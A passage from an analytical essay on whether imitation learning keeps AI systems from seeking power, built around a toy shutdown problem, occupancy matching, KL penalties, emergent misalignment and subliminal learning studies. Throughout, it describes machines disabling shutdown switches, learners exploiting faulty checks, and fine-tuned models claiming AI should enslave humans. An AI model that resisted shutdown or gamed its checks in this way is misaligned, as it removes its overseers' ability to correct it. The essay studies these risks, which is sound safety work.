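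Thorstad also argues that a designer could easily reverse the count. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, "Dreamland", where the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems favour going there. Giving the machine sixteen harmless actions in OFF would have the same effect in the shutdown problem. Sixteen of its twenty options would then be in OFF, so a reward maximizer would accept shutdown in four fifths of the arrangements.

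A defender of the theorems could reply that a sensible agent would value all sheep-counting about equally, so the extra states shouldn't matter. Thorstad answers that this reply gives up counting options, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown. His point also applies to the shutdown problem as it stands, because the four actions in the POWER state all leave the machine where it is.

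His last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and we can learn little about what it will do by imagining those values rearranged. A person who would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her did not come close to having the opposite preference, because upbringing, like training, makes some values far more likely than others.

That objection applies strongly to exact imitation, because the demonstrations select the behaviour and nothing rearranges it afterwards. It applies less to discriminator errors, which are by definition what training failed to get right. But there is also no reason to expect those errors to fall evenly across all arrangements. The four-to-one ratio is therefore a reason to measure errors in high-power states, but a poor estimate of how often those errors will cause problems.

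### Learning to plan from people who plan

A planner could also arise inside the imitator, even without a learned reward. In a short post, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger argues that because people plan, a flexible model trained to imitate their decisions should learn something close to their planning process, though probably not exactly the right one. It could, for instance, learn to plan without people's limits on how far ahead they look or how much they want. In his view, such a planner would likely have instrumental goals, which are worth pursuing for the sake of almost any other goal, and could be dangerous.

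Suppose a demonstrator looks only one step ahead. Disabling the switch takes effort that reduces its reward by 2, and each step in the POWER state adds 1. The demonstrator accepts shutdown because it foresees a discounted benefit of only 0.9. A planner with the same preferences and no limit on its horizon foresees a benefit of 9, so it disables the switch.

Cohen and Hutter interpret Krueger as saying that optimal planning is a simpler idea than human planning, so a learner that prefers simple explanations may settle on it. They reply that a predictor has to explain all its data, and that a model would be strange if it had people acting like people in most situations and like perfect optimizers in a few. Nobody could build a data set of only optimal actions, because people can't reliably recognize them. And if optimal planning includes taking over the world to make sure of success, no human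 has ever planned optimally in any context.

Krueger's worry doesn't quite depend on optimal planning being simpler, because it also applies if the learner gets the process slightly wrong. Cohen and Hutter also consider a version of this worry, without attributing it to him. They answer that training rewards a model for how well it explains the data, regardless of how similar it is to a better model. If a small change would improve the predictions, an advanced learner will probably make it.

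Their reply is convincing when the data include situations where the two kinds of planner would act differently. In the example, a single recording of the demonstrator accepting a permanent shutdown rules out the planner with no limit. Large collections of human behaviour contain plenty of such evidence, since people constantly pass up actions that would serve their goals.

The reply is much weaker when the data come from a narrow set of tasks. Suppose every recorded run ends after one step in the POWER state. Disabling the switch then gains each planner only 0.9, and both accept. Their predictions are equally good, so training does not favor either one until the machine runs for longer. Krueger's argument is strong here, though it does not refute the exact-match result, which assumes the imitator stays in the same environment.

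Krueger was unsure how much the problem matters. He noted that small mistakes in imitation may be harmless, and that designers could restrict the model to make planning-like solutions less likely.

### Adversarial imitation in language models, 2025–2026

Researchers now use several forms of adversarial imitation to train language models, mostly by judging whole responses. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* describes RARO (2025), which trains a model together with a critic that compares the model's answers with an expert's. *GLARE* (2026) applies the approach to continuing the record of a meeting. Its discriminator learns to rank a positive example above several responses from the current model, and the discriminator's scores become the reward. The model supplies new negative examples as it improves, so the reward keeps changing.

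Other training methods, such as self-play, have the same structure. In self-play, a model learns from comparisons between its own responses and human ones. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) describes this as a game between a reward that separates the two sources and a model trained to close the gap. The paper treats each response as a single choice that ends the round, so no response affects the situation the model faces next, and the worry about long-term planning largely disappears. But the runaway response length shows that a learner can exploit a frozen reward even within a single response.

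These systems also do not reach an exact match. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* reports three experiments in which adversarial training brought ordinary instruction-tuned models' responses closer to the demonstrations on the eight features. The distance fell by about 69% and 78% in two experiments with a Qwen model, but by only 10% with a Gemma model. A discriminator could still distinguish all three trained models' responses from the demonstrations. The demonstrations came from other AI models, so even a perfect match would have copied those models' behaviour, which might differ from a person's.

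Some methods aim for something other than a match. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) multiply the discriminator's estimate that a response is human by 1 if the response passes an automatic check and by 0 if it fails. On a bug-fixing task, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits about as small as human ones. Training on the automatic check alone led the model to rewrite whole programs.

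Damani and colleagues also tested a number puzzle with a deliberately faulty check. Training on the check alone taught the model to exploit the fault. When the discriminator was included, real accuracy rose from 20% to 60% and the model cheated very little. Imitation can therefore restrain a reward-seeking learner, at least in a simple test where cheating looks unlike anything in the demonstrations.

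But the combined reward does not limit power-seeking to the demonstrator's level. Suppose the machine in the shutdown problem can pass the check only by staying on. Accepting shutdown then earns zero, however human it looks, while disabling the switch earns something as long as the discriminator gives it any chance of being human. A reward maximizer would therefore always disable the switch. Damani and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which would weaken this effect. In their bug-fixing experiment, the discriminator also did not receive the model's written reasoning, so the pressure to look human applied only to the finished code.

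On-policy distillation keeps the imitator's practice runs but needs no discriminator. The imitator, or "student", writes a response, and a teacher model gives its own probabilities for the next token at each point. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, include the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 models among their representative cases. One common version scores each token the student chooses by

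log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the imitator in the shutdown problem disables the switch with probability 0.2 and the teacher does so with probability 0.1, disabling the switch gets a score of −0.69 and accepting shutdown gets 0.12. When the two policies agree, every score is zero.

Whether this kind of training rewards foresight depends on the method. Song and Zheng describe GKD as matching the teacher's next-token probabilities at each point in the text. An error in those probabilities at one point then has no direct effect on the choices that led there. MiniLLM compares whole sequences and accounts for how each token changes what comes later, which brings back the planner's incentive to steer towards high scores. The difference matters more for agents that use tools, because their actions change the situations they face next.

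## The case that a match is silent about states the demonstrator never visited

An exact match determines the imitator's policy only in the states the demonstrator visits. Suppose the demonstrator in the shutdown problem always accepts shutdown, rather than nine times in ten. Its occupancies are then 1 for accepting, 9 for OFF, and 0 for disabling the switch and for everything in the POWER state. An exact imitator never disables the switch either, but the match doesn't restrict what it would do in the POWER state if something else put it there.

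### Zero divided by zero

In the POWER state, the formula for recovering a policy now gives 0/0 for every action. So an imitator that would choose at random there and one that would repeat a single action forever both match the demonstrator's occupancy exactly.

In the original problem this freedom makes little difference, because all four actions leave the machine where it is. Suppose there is also a fifth action, restoring the switch, which leads to OFF, and the demonstrator would take it at once if it ever reached the POWER state. No recording shows this, so an exact imitator might restore the switch or stay in the POWER state for good.

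How much this matters depends on how the machine reaches a state the demonstrator never visited. Suppose a fault breaks the switch in a fraction δ of runs, just as the machine accepts shutdown, and leaves the machine in the POWER state. The imitator and the demonstrator behave identically in all other runs. Since the share of time in the POWER state cannot exceed 1 in any run, the imitator's average share can exceed the demonstrator's by at most δ. With δ = 0.01, an imitator that stays in the POWER state after the fault has an average share of 0.009 and the demonstrator has 0.0009, so the excess is 0.0081, below the limit of 0.01.

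If the operators instead start the machine in the POWER state, that limit disappears. The demonstrator would spend only one step there, which is a tenth of its discounted time, while the imitator could spend all of its own time there. The excess is 0.9 in this example and approaches 1 as the discount factor approaches 1. Starting the machine there breaks the assumption that the imitator starts where the demonstrator did, but designers often break that assumption on purpose because they want the system to handle new situations.

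The limit for faults is also less reassuring when a system has many copies. With a million machines and δ = 0.001, about a thousand end up in the POWER state, and the match does not constrain what any of them does next.

### Other players and unvisited states

Other agents can also push a system into unfamiliar states because they gain from doing so. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) studies a mediator that learns to coordinate several agents by recommending actions to them. Its example is a navigation app that learns from an earlier version how to route drivers. If every driver obeys, matching the earlier version's behaviour is enough. But a driver in a hurry may ignore a slow route, and the app must then recommend routes in traffic conditions that the earlier version never produced.

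Tang and colleagues proved that a mediator can match the demonstrator's occupancy measure exactly and still give some agent a much larger incentive to disobey than the demonstrator does. The difference can grow in proportion to the length of the game. More recordings don't help, because even infinitely many would contain nothing about states that only a disobedient agent can reach.

Bergerault and colleagues adapt the result to games that never end, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Their demonstrators play a Nash equilibrium, so no player could do better by changing only its own policy. The paper measures how exploitable a set of policies is by the most any one player could gain from such a change. Theorem 2 gives a game in which the imitators match the demonstrators exactly, but this gain still grows as 1/(1−γ).

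The game has two players and a series of numbered states. Both players receive a reward of 1 for each step in an odd-numbered state and 0 for each step in an even-numbered state.

1. Both demonstrators choose action a₁ in the starting state s₀, and the game continues through even-numbered states. They never visit s₁, where both would choose a₃.
2. The imitators have the same policies except in s₁, where both would choose a₁. Nobody visits s₁, so the occupancy measures are identical.
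3. The first player now switches to a₂ in both s₀ and s₁, while the second keeps to the imitators' policy. The game moves to s₁ and continues through odd-numbered states, paying 1 at every step after the first.

The first player gains 1/(1−γ) − 1, which is 9 when γ is 0.9 and 99 when γ is 0.99. Among the demonstrators, the second player chooses a₃ in s₁, which is meant to prevent this gain. With the rewards as printed, the first player would still collect one reward in s₁ before a₃ took effect, so the demonstrators are not quite at an equilibrium. But that reward is worth only 0.9 when γ is 0.9, and if it were removed from the game, the imitators' gap would still grow as 1/(1−γ).

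Exploitability in this game differs from power-seeking because the rewards are shared, so the second player benefits from being "exploited", and neither player gains lasting control. Tang and colleagues also proved that the problem disappears when there is only one agent, because nobody else can then move the game into unvisited states. Applying the theorem to a machine that resists shutdown is therefore an inference. The reason for the failure still carries over, since two policies with identical occupancy measures can differ greatly once something moves them into states they don't normally visit. In the shutdown problem, this could be caused by a fault, a new starting point or a person who wants the machine to stay on.

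Researchers know two ways to close the gap. Bergerault and colleagues show that if the demonstrators visit every state, an exact match leaves the imitators no more exploitable than the demonstrators. Tang and colleagues give one algorithm for demonstrations with good coverage and another for a demonstrator who can answer questions about states the learner reaches. Their upper bound on the extra incentive to disobey under ordinary behavioural cloning is inversely proportional to a measure of coverage, so it becomes useless as coverage approaches zero.

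### People with unprecedented power

The record of human behaviour also has this kind of gap, because nobody has ever had the means to take total control of humanity. Some people might well take control if they could, which weakens the historical premise of Cohen and Hutter's argument.

One answer is that a good imitator would never get close to that opportunity. Most people who received ten million dollars would invest it safely rather than gamble it for a chance at ten trillion, because extra money matters less the more one has. People also tend to gain power slowly. An imitator that shared these habits would stop accumulating power long before it could control everyone, and many such imitators would limit one another. Very few people would choose extinction even with total control, because they care about their families and want others to think well of them.

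The critic can reply that people also accumulate slowly because they lack ability. Someone who won't risk a fortune for ten trillion dollars might still accept the money if getting it were easy. An imitator far more capable than any person would find many things easy that people find hard.

The answer is strongest for the early steps towards power, because people often face those choices and recordings contain many examples. It gives good reason to think that an imitator with roughly human abilities would not steer itself into the unvisited region. It is much weaker for an imitator that somebody places there, or one whose abilities open up routes that no person ever had.

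### Imitators that cannot rule things out

A careful imitator would be uncertain about what its demonstrator would do in a new situation. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues show that a reinforcement learner can take advantage of that uncertainty. They consider a common way of training language models, which starts with a model that predicts human text and then improves it by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

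KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

which is zero when p and q are the same and infinite if p ever does something that q never does.

The designers want the learner to stay close to the demonstrator, but the penalty measures its distance from an imitator, and a learner can be close to the imitator while being far from the demonstrator. Suppose the demonstrator always accepts shutdown and the imitator, which is uncertain of this, disables the switch with probability 0.01. The KL divergence of the demonstrator from the imitator is only 0.01. A learner that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the demonstrator, because it sometimes does what the demonstrator never does. A learner that always disables the switch has a divergence from the imitator of log 100, or about 4.6, so a penalty that allowed a total of 5 would permit it.

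Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator. The imitator considers every policy that a computer program could produce, gives shorter programs more weight at the start, and updates the weights as it observes the demonstrator.

1. Choose an event that has never happened, and take any program that might describe the demonstrator.
2. Modify the program so that it behaves as before until the event happens and then pursues nearly the highest possible reward.
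3. Both versions have predicted everything so far equally well, so the recordings cannot favour the original. Their relative weights depend only on how much longer the modified program is.
4. When the event happens, the imitator therefore still gives some probability to reward-seeking. The learner can adopt that behaviour at a limited cost in KL divergence.

If the modification takes 20 extra bits of code, for instance, the imitator assigns a probability of at least about one in a million to the reward-seeking behaviour. The penalty for adopting that behaviour is then at most about 14, on the same scale as the 4.6 above. This limit holds even if the demonstrator would never act that way, and it covers the learner's whole remaining life, so the penalty does not build up with each step.

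More recordings help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened. After a long enough history, the simplest such event should be harder to describe, which makes the modified program longer. But Cohen and colleagues proved that this increase is slower than that of any computable function that grows without limit. They compare it to companies developing self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous data sets.

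Cohen and colleagues also tested the idea with Mixtral, an openly available language model. A learner based on Mixtral played a teacher in a conversation, and Mixtral itself played the student. A separate model scored how positive the student's replies were, and higher scores earned the learner more reward. The researchers capped the learner's total KL divergence from Mixtral at 10 or 20 for a whole conversation of 256 tokens.

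The learner, which played the teacher, learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the scoring model gave an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came in the first few turns, and after that mutual silence was the natural continuation of the conversation. With a limit of 20, the learner also switched to single line spacing to fit in more replies. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated Mixtral's original teacher above the trained one in 85% of comparisons for the lower limit and 89% for the higher one.

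A divergence of 10 is enough to make an event with a probability of 1 in 22,000 certain. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would include a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to an unhappy student. If they are right, the learner's divergence from Mixtral stayed within the limit, but its divergence from the people Mixtral imitates exceeded it.

The evidence for the full theorem is limited, because the ideal imitator cannot be computed and silence is a simple behaviour that hardly counts as power-seeking. The experiment does show that a learner can find and amplify behaviour to which an imitator assigns a low but nonzero probability. The theorem doesn't apply directly to GAIL, whose reward comes from the match itself, with no second goal. It applies more naturally to systems that combine imitation with another reward.

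The choice of distance matters as well. If designers limit the learner's total variation distance from a copy of the demonstrator, the learner can still take actions the demonstrator never takes, even if the copy is perfect. With a limit of 0.05, it could disable the switch in 5% of runs. Requiring a finite KL divergence from the demonstrator would rule this out. The Jensen-Shannon divergence used in GAIL is always finite, so a small value does not rule out such actions.

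### Asking for help when uncertain

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the Bayesian imitator with the cautious one that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed. The cautious imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its leading candidate policies gives that action. If the demonstrator's policy is among those candidates, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A learner's KL divergence from this imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so a limit on the first also limits the second.

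Suppose a fault puts the machine in the POWER state for the first time, so the recordings don't show what the demonstrator would do there. One leading candidate policy restores the switch, and another stays. Each gives the other's action a probability of zero, so the lowest probability among the candidates is zero for both actions. The imitator therefore takes neither action on its own and asks the demonstrator, who restores the switch.

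The proposal requires a person to be available to answer requests, perhaps indefinitely, although the requests become rare over time. It may also prevent the learner from doing useful things that no person would do. Nobody knows how to build a practical version for large models. Cohen and colleagues mention using several models and treating their disagreement as uncertainty, but are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all the models might miss the same possibility.

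The shutdown problem adds a difficulty because the machine has to ask before it acts and then wait for the answer. Asking for help limits power-seeking only if the part of the system that decides when to ask is reliable in unfamiliar states.

### How fine-tuned language models fill the gap

Experiments on language models offer evidence about what imitators do outside their demonstrations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the training data contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new coding requests.

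Betley and colleagues then asked eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second copy of GPT-4o judged the answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

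Control models trained on secure code did not show the effect, nor did models trained to comply with harmful requests. In another control, the training answers contained the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. Those models did not become broadly misaligned either. Two imitators can therefore learn to write the same flawed code and behave very differently elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues), the first report of the effect, pooled ten training runs for the insecure models and six for each control, so the difference does not depend on one unusual run.

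The effect does not depend on training with code. Betley and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to be evil and asked it to continue number sequences. They then removed the instructions and trained new models on about 15,000 of the sequences. The new models also gave misaligned answers, most often when the questions had the same format as the training data. Training on numbers from a model without the evil instructions produced almost no misalignment. The effect also appeared in a model that had never been trained as an assistant, so the usual safety training does not cause it.

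*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* shows that a model can learn to write insecure code without changing in other ways, but that becoming broadly misaligned is a more stable and more efficient solution. Experts surveyed in advance failed to predict the broad misalignment. The result is close to a direct demonstration of the 0/0 problem, since several policies fit the demonstrations and training selects one for reasons that have little to do with what the demonstrator would have done.

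Those reasons seem to lie partly in the model's earlier training. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how misaligned a model's answers to particular questions would be after fine-tuning by looking at how it processed those questions beforehand. They also varied the learning schedule to look for runs that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong examples. Both results suggest that designers cannot expect to close the gap just by training more carefully on the same demonstrations.

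These experiments measure models' statements about power, not power-seeking behavior. Betley and colleagues caution that answers to their questions may not predict practical harm. Most of the data sets were also at least partly artificial. In one follow-up they review, training on incorrect answers written by people also caused broad misalignment, but the models became much less coherent.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

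The demonstrator's hidden tendencies can also shape what the imitator does in states the demonstrator never visited. In Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a "teacher" model with some trait generates data unrelated to the trait, and a "student" model learns to imitate the data. One teacher was instructed to love owls and generated only sequences of numbers. After training on them, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without those instructions showed no such change. Cloud and colleagues call this transfer of traits subliminal learning.

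Students acquired misalignment in the same way. A GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code generated the numbers, and the researchers removed 34 integers with bad associations, such as 666. The students still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate for students of well-behaved teachers. When the data were correct solutions to school mathematics problems, filtered to remove visible signs of misalignment, the rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for the controls. Each figure comes from five training runs.

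An imitator can therefore acquire a tendency that its demonstrations never show. For example, a demonstrator might always accept shutdown but be disposed to keep power if it ever had any. Recordings of it accepting shutdown would look safe, but a student trained on them could still end up with the same disposition to keep power.

The same mechanism could help the designers, because a student would tend to become harmless by imitating a harmless teacher. Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and a teacher start from the same network, and the teacher has taken one small training step, then imitating the teacher on any data moves the student in a direction that agrees with the teacher's step or, in rare cases, is neutral to it. But the shared starting point is essential, and in the experiments traits passed only between models with the same or closely matched starting points. People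 don't share starting weights with a neural network, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that an imitator of people will do what people would have done in situations they never met.

Later work casts doubt on how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights and leaves the original network unchanged. The effect grew and then shrank as they increased the number of added weights, and it vanished when they trained the whole network. It also depended on context. A Qwen model that learned from a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when given the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) as in training. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, not far above the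 original 9%.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on traits. This is convincing for the small open models they tested, but less clear for the OpenAI models that showed the strongest effects, because OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works. The dependence on context also has a downside for safety, because testing can easily miss a tendency that appears only under certain instructions.

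A student may also acquire traits that differ from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student often becomes more likely to show traits related to the teacher's, and that these traits form clusters. If that holds for more serious traits, testing a student only for its teacher's known faults would not be enough.

### Testing GAIL in an unvisited state

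All of these language models are supervised imitators, trained without a discriminator or practice runs. The experiments show how such models act in situations their demonstrations didn't cover, and an imitator trained with GAIL may act differently there.

There is some reason to expect GAIL to do better, because early in training its imitator tries actions the demonstrator never takes. Suppose the demonstrator always accepts shutdown, while the imitator disables the switch half the time, usually stays in the POWER state and only occasionally restores the switch. A perfect discriminator gives every action in the POWER state a learned reward of 0, because the demonstrator never took any of them. OFF earns about 1.1 per step. Restoring the switch therefore leads to a total future reward of about 9.9, while staying in the POWER state earns nothing. The imitator learns to return to states the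 demonstrator visited, even though no demonstration shows how.

This lesson is limited because it draws the imitator towards states the demonstrator visited, so the imitator learns to leave the POWER state even if the demonstrator would have stayed there. The lesson also depends on practice. Once the imitator stops disabling the switch, it no longer visits the POWER state, so neither the discriminator nor the policy gets new data from there. Later updates can then change the network's behaviour in that state without anyone noticing. If practice never reaches a state, the perfect discriminator's output there is also 0/0.

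A fairly simple experiment could settle how an imitator trained with GAIL acts in states its demonstrator never visited. It needs a simulated environment with many states in which a machine has escaped shutdown, so that the imitator's network has to generalize. It also needs two demonstrators that always accept shutdown, so their ordinary recordings look the same. If placed in one of the escaped states, the first demonstrator would restore the shutdown switch, while the second would stay in the escaped state.

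1. Train one group of imitators by behavioural cloning, a second by GAIL with practice runs that can enter the escape states, and a third by GAIL with those states blocked. Use many different starting networks in each group.
2. Keep only the imitators that match the demonstrators closely in ordinary runs.
3. Start each of these in the escape states and measure how much time it spends there before restoring the switch, if it ever does.
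4. Compare the results with both demonstrators and across the three groups.

If the second group nearly always restores the switch and the third does not, GAIL's protection comes from practice, and designers would need to ensure that training covers the dangerous states. If both GAIL groups stay in power more than the cloned group, the learned reward adds power-seeking in states the demonstrator never visited. To run a similar test on language models, researchers could train a successor to GPT-4o or an open model on the insecure-code data with a token-level discriminator, then ask it Betley and colleagues' eight questions. If it gave misaligned answers about as often as a supervised copy of the same model, the existing evidence would carry over to adversarial imitation.

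## Which measures of power-seeking an occupancy match fixes

Even in states the demonstrator visits often, an imitator that exactly matches the demonstrator's occupancy can be more power-seeking on some measures. If the demonstrator is stationary, each run has the same probability under both policies, so the two policies score the same on every measure. But people remember what they did earlier and differ from one another, so matching human demonstrators fixes only some measures of power-seeking.

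### Discounted totals

A policy's expected reward depends only on its occupancy measure, and the same is true of the expected discounted total of any other per-step score c(s,a):

E[Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ)] = Σ ρ(s,a) c(s,a)

For a demonstrator with memory, ρ(s,a) is the sum over steps t of γᵗ times the probability of being in s and taking a at step t. RL Theory's lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* derive the equation in a few lines. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so step t contributes γᵗ times the probability of each pair times that pair's score. Adding up a pair's terms over all steps gives its occupancy times its score.

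The derivation assumes nothing about how the demonstrator chooses actions, so it also covers people with long memories and groups of people who disagree. An exact occupancy match therefore always fixes the share of discounted time spent in the POWER state and the average Turner score of the states visited.

These measures are linear in the occupancy measure, meaning that each is a weighted sum of occupancies. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2024) shows that the expected value of a linear measure is the same for one run as for the average of a thousand. With other measures, the number of runs can matter. The paper's counterexample has the same layout as the original shutdown problem, in which a starting state leads to one of two absorbing states. Its measure is the sum of the squared shares of time spent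 in each state, which is higher when the time is more concentrated. For the shutdown demonstrator, the average occupancies give 0.67, but each individual run gives 0.82, because no run divides its time between OFF and the POWER state.

A more natural example is the probability that the machine spends over half its discounted time in the POWER state. The demonstrator spends 90% of its discounted time there in a tenth of runs and none in the others, so its average is 9%. A machine that spends 9% of its discounted time there in every run has the same average.

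### A group of demonstrators who disagree

In a variant of the shutdown problem, the operators leave the machine running, with the switch within its reach. At each step in ON, the machine can keep working and stay in ON, or disable the switch and move permanently to the POWER state. The recordings come from many people. Ten percent of them disable the switch at the first step, and the rest never do.

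With γ = 0.9, disabling the switch has an occupancy of 0.1, and continuing to work has an occupancy of 9 because nine tenths of the demonstrators do it forever. A stationary imitator with the same occupancies must disable the switch with probability 0.1/9.1, or about 1.1%, at every step. Its discounted totals match the demonstrators' exactly, and both spend 9% of their discounted time in the POWER state, but their runs are very different.

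| Decisions so far | Demonstrators who have disabled the switch | Imitator runs that have disabled it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 10.5% |
| 50 | 10% | 42% |
| 100 | 10% | 67% |
| 500 | 10% | 99.6% |

A person who keeps working at the first step will keep working forever, but the imitator has a new chance of disabling the switch at every step. The imitator is less power-seeking than the group at first and becomes more power-seeking than the group at the tenth decision. Every imitator eventually disables the switch.

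Further training with GAIL wouldn't correct this. The discriminator classifies one state-action pair at a time, and the pairs have the same distribution for the imitator and the demonstrators, so even a perfect discriminator would output 1/2 everywhere.

The share of runs that have ever disabled the switch is also a total of per-step scores, but it weights every step equally, and the match fixes only totals that use its own discount factor. Measuring the same behaviour with a discount factor of 0.99 would put the demonstrators in the POWER state for 9.9% of their discounted time and the imitator for 52%. Training with a discount factor of 0.99 would lower the imitator's rate of disabling the switch to about 0.11% per step, but about 67% of runs would still have disabled it after 1,000 decisions.

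A single demonstrator with a memory can cause the same problem. Suppose one person always works for ten steps and disables the switch on the eleventh. The matching stationary imitator disables it with probability 5.1% at every step, so in 41% of runs it has disabled the switch by the end of the tenth step. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) lists ordinary sources of memory in reinforcement learning, including ensembles of policies and policies that keep updating as they act. A demonstrator who is still learning during the recordings is similar.

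### Why a stationary match always exists

However much a demonstrator's policy depends on the past, a standard theorem guarantees that a memoryless, stationary policy exists with the same discounted occupancy measure from the same start. RL Theory constructs this policy as Syed and colleagues do, by dividing each state-action pair's occupancy by its state's total. This works because the environment's next state depends only on the current state and action, even if the demonstrator's choice of action depended on much more. The demonstrator's occupancies therefore satisfy the Bellman flow constraints.

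In the example, the total occupancy of ON must equal 1 for the start plus 0.9 times the occupancy of keeping working. The stationary policy keeps working 90 times out of 91, so its total must be 9.1, the same as the demonstrators' total.

Laroche and Tachet Des Combes (2023), in *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs*, note that textbooks have given this result for decades for countable sets of states and actions. They extend it to continuous sets and show that it can fail when occupancies are infinite. For example, without discounting, the demonstrators in the mixed group disable the switch an average of 0.1 times per run. No stationary policy can match that average, because a policy with any positive chance of disabling the switch will eventually do so, for an average of 1, and a policy with no chance has an average of 0.

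The theorem means that a stationary imitator loses no expected reward. It is only partly reassuring about power-seeking, because the imitator can match occupancy perfectly while discarding the information that kept most of the demonstrators away from the switch.

### Averaging people in two different ways

Sheebaelhamd, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Split the Differences, Pool the Rest*, study a related problem in which demonstrators pursue different objectives. If one driver cares most about speed and another about safety, a model trained on both may drive fast in some places and cautiously in others, which serves neither purpose well. They prove that, even with unlimited data, behavioural cloning on pooled demonstrations can produce a policy that some other policy beats on every objective by at least 1/(3(1−γ)). With γ = 0.9, that is 3.3 points out of a possible 10.

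Their analysis distinguishes between averaging people's occupancy measures and averaging their policies, which give very different results in the mixed group. Averaging occupancies gives the imitator that disables the switch 1.1% of the time, because the people who keep working contribute far more visits to ON. If the designers instead asked every person what they would do in ON and trained on the answers, a tenth would say "disable", so the imitator would disable the switch with probability 0.1 at every step. It would have disabled the switch within ten decisions in 65% of runs, and its discounted share of time in the POWER state would be 47%. Averaging policies doesn't preserve even the linear measures.

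Sheebaelhamd and colleagues recommend training a separate imitator for each demonstrator. Each imitator learns from its own demonstrator's data, plus everyone's data from states where no two demonstrators acted differently. In the mixed group, this would produce some imitators that disable the switch at once and others that never do. Picking one at random for each run, and using it throughout, restores the demonstrators' 10%. The designers could also choose not to use the imitators that disable the switch, which they can't do when one policy represents everybody. The method requires records of who produced which data, which large collections of text often lack.

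### Adding memory to the state

A defender of occupancy matching can reply that the examples define the state too narrowly, and that the designers should record and match everything the demonstrators' choices depend on.

An imitator can sometimes match the demonstrators' power-seeking if its policy depends on the time step as well as the state. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* uses a separate occupancy measure for each time step, and such a policy can match all of them, however much of the past the demonstrator remembers. Since the machine never leaves the POWER state, its probability of being there at a given step equals its probability of having disabled the switch by then. Matching the occupancy at every step therefore gives the imitator the same column in the table as the demonstrators. The imitator disables the switch with probability 0.1 at the first step and never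 afterwards. The match covers only the recorded steps, so if the recordings stop after 100 steps, it doesn't determine what the imitator does at step 101.

Giving an imitator a clock doesn't always make up for a lack of memory. Suppose a machine receives a spare server by chance half the time, then has one opportunity to claim a server for itself, and the state at that point doesn't include how many it already has. The demonstrator remembers and claims a server only if it has none, so it always ends up with exactly one. An imitator with the same occupancies claims a server half the time, whether or not it already has one. It also ends up with one on average, but it has none in a quarter of runs and two in another quarter, and the runs with two would concern anyone worried about machines that gather resources.

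The most thorough solution is to include the whole history in the state, as Cohen and colleagues do for their cautious imitator, so their limit on unlikely events also covers demonstrators with memory. In the mixed group, including the history also removes the need to identify each person, because anyone who has kept working once must belong to the 90%.

Language models already have some of this memory, since their state can include all the text so far, but the history usually ends with the conversation. A person who would never disable the switch today will probably not disable it tomorrow either. An imitator that starts each conversation with no memory of the last may in effect draw a new person from the group each time. The chance that it disables the switch at least once then grows with each conversation, as it does with each restart of a machine whose operators keep restarting it.

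Longer histories also make the problem of unvisited states worse, because most long histories occur at most once in the data. A match over long histories would be more informative if the designers could achieve it, but it is harder to learn.

### Matching the spread of outcomes

A less demanding target is the distribution of a run's total score, called the return distribution. In the server example, if each server scores 1, the demonstrator's return is always 1 and the imitator's is 0, 1 or 2. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* measures the difference by Wasserstein distance, the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns one distribution into the other. Here a quarter of the imitator's probability must move from 0 to 1 and another quarter from 2 to 1, so the distance is 0.5.

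Changing how often the imitator claims a server can't reduce this distance, because it only exchanges runs with no claimed servers for runs with two. The paper proves that such gaps can occur in as few as three steps. It gives a case in which every policy without memory, even one with a clock, is at least 0.5 away from the demonstrator.

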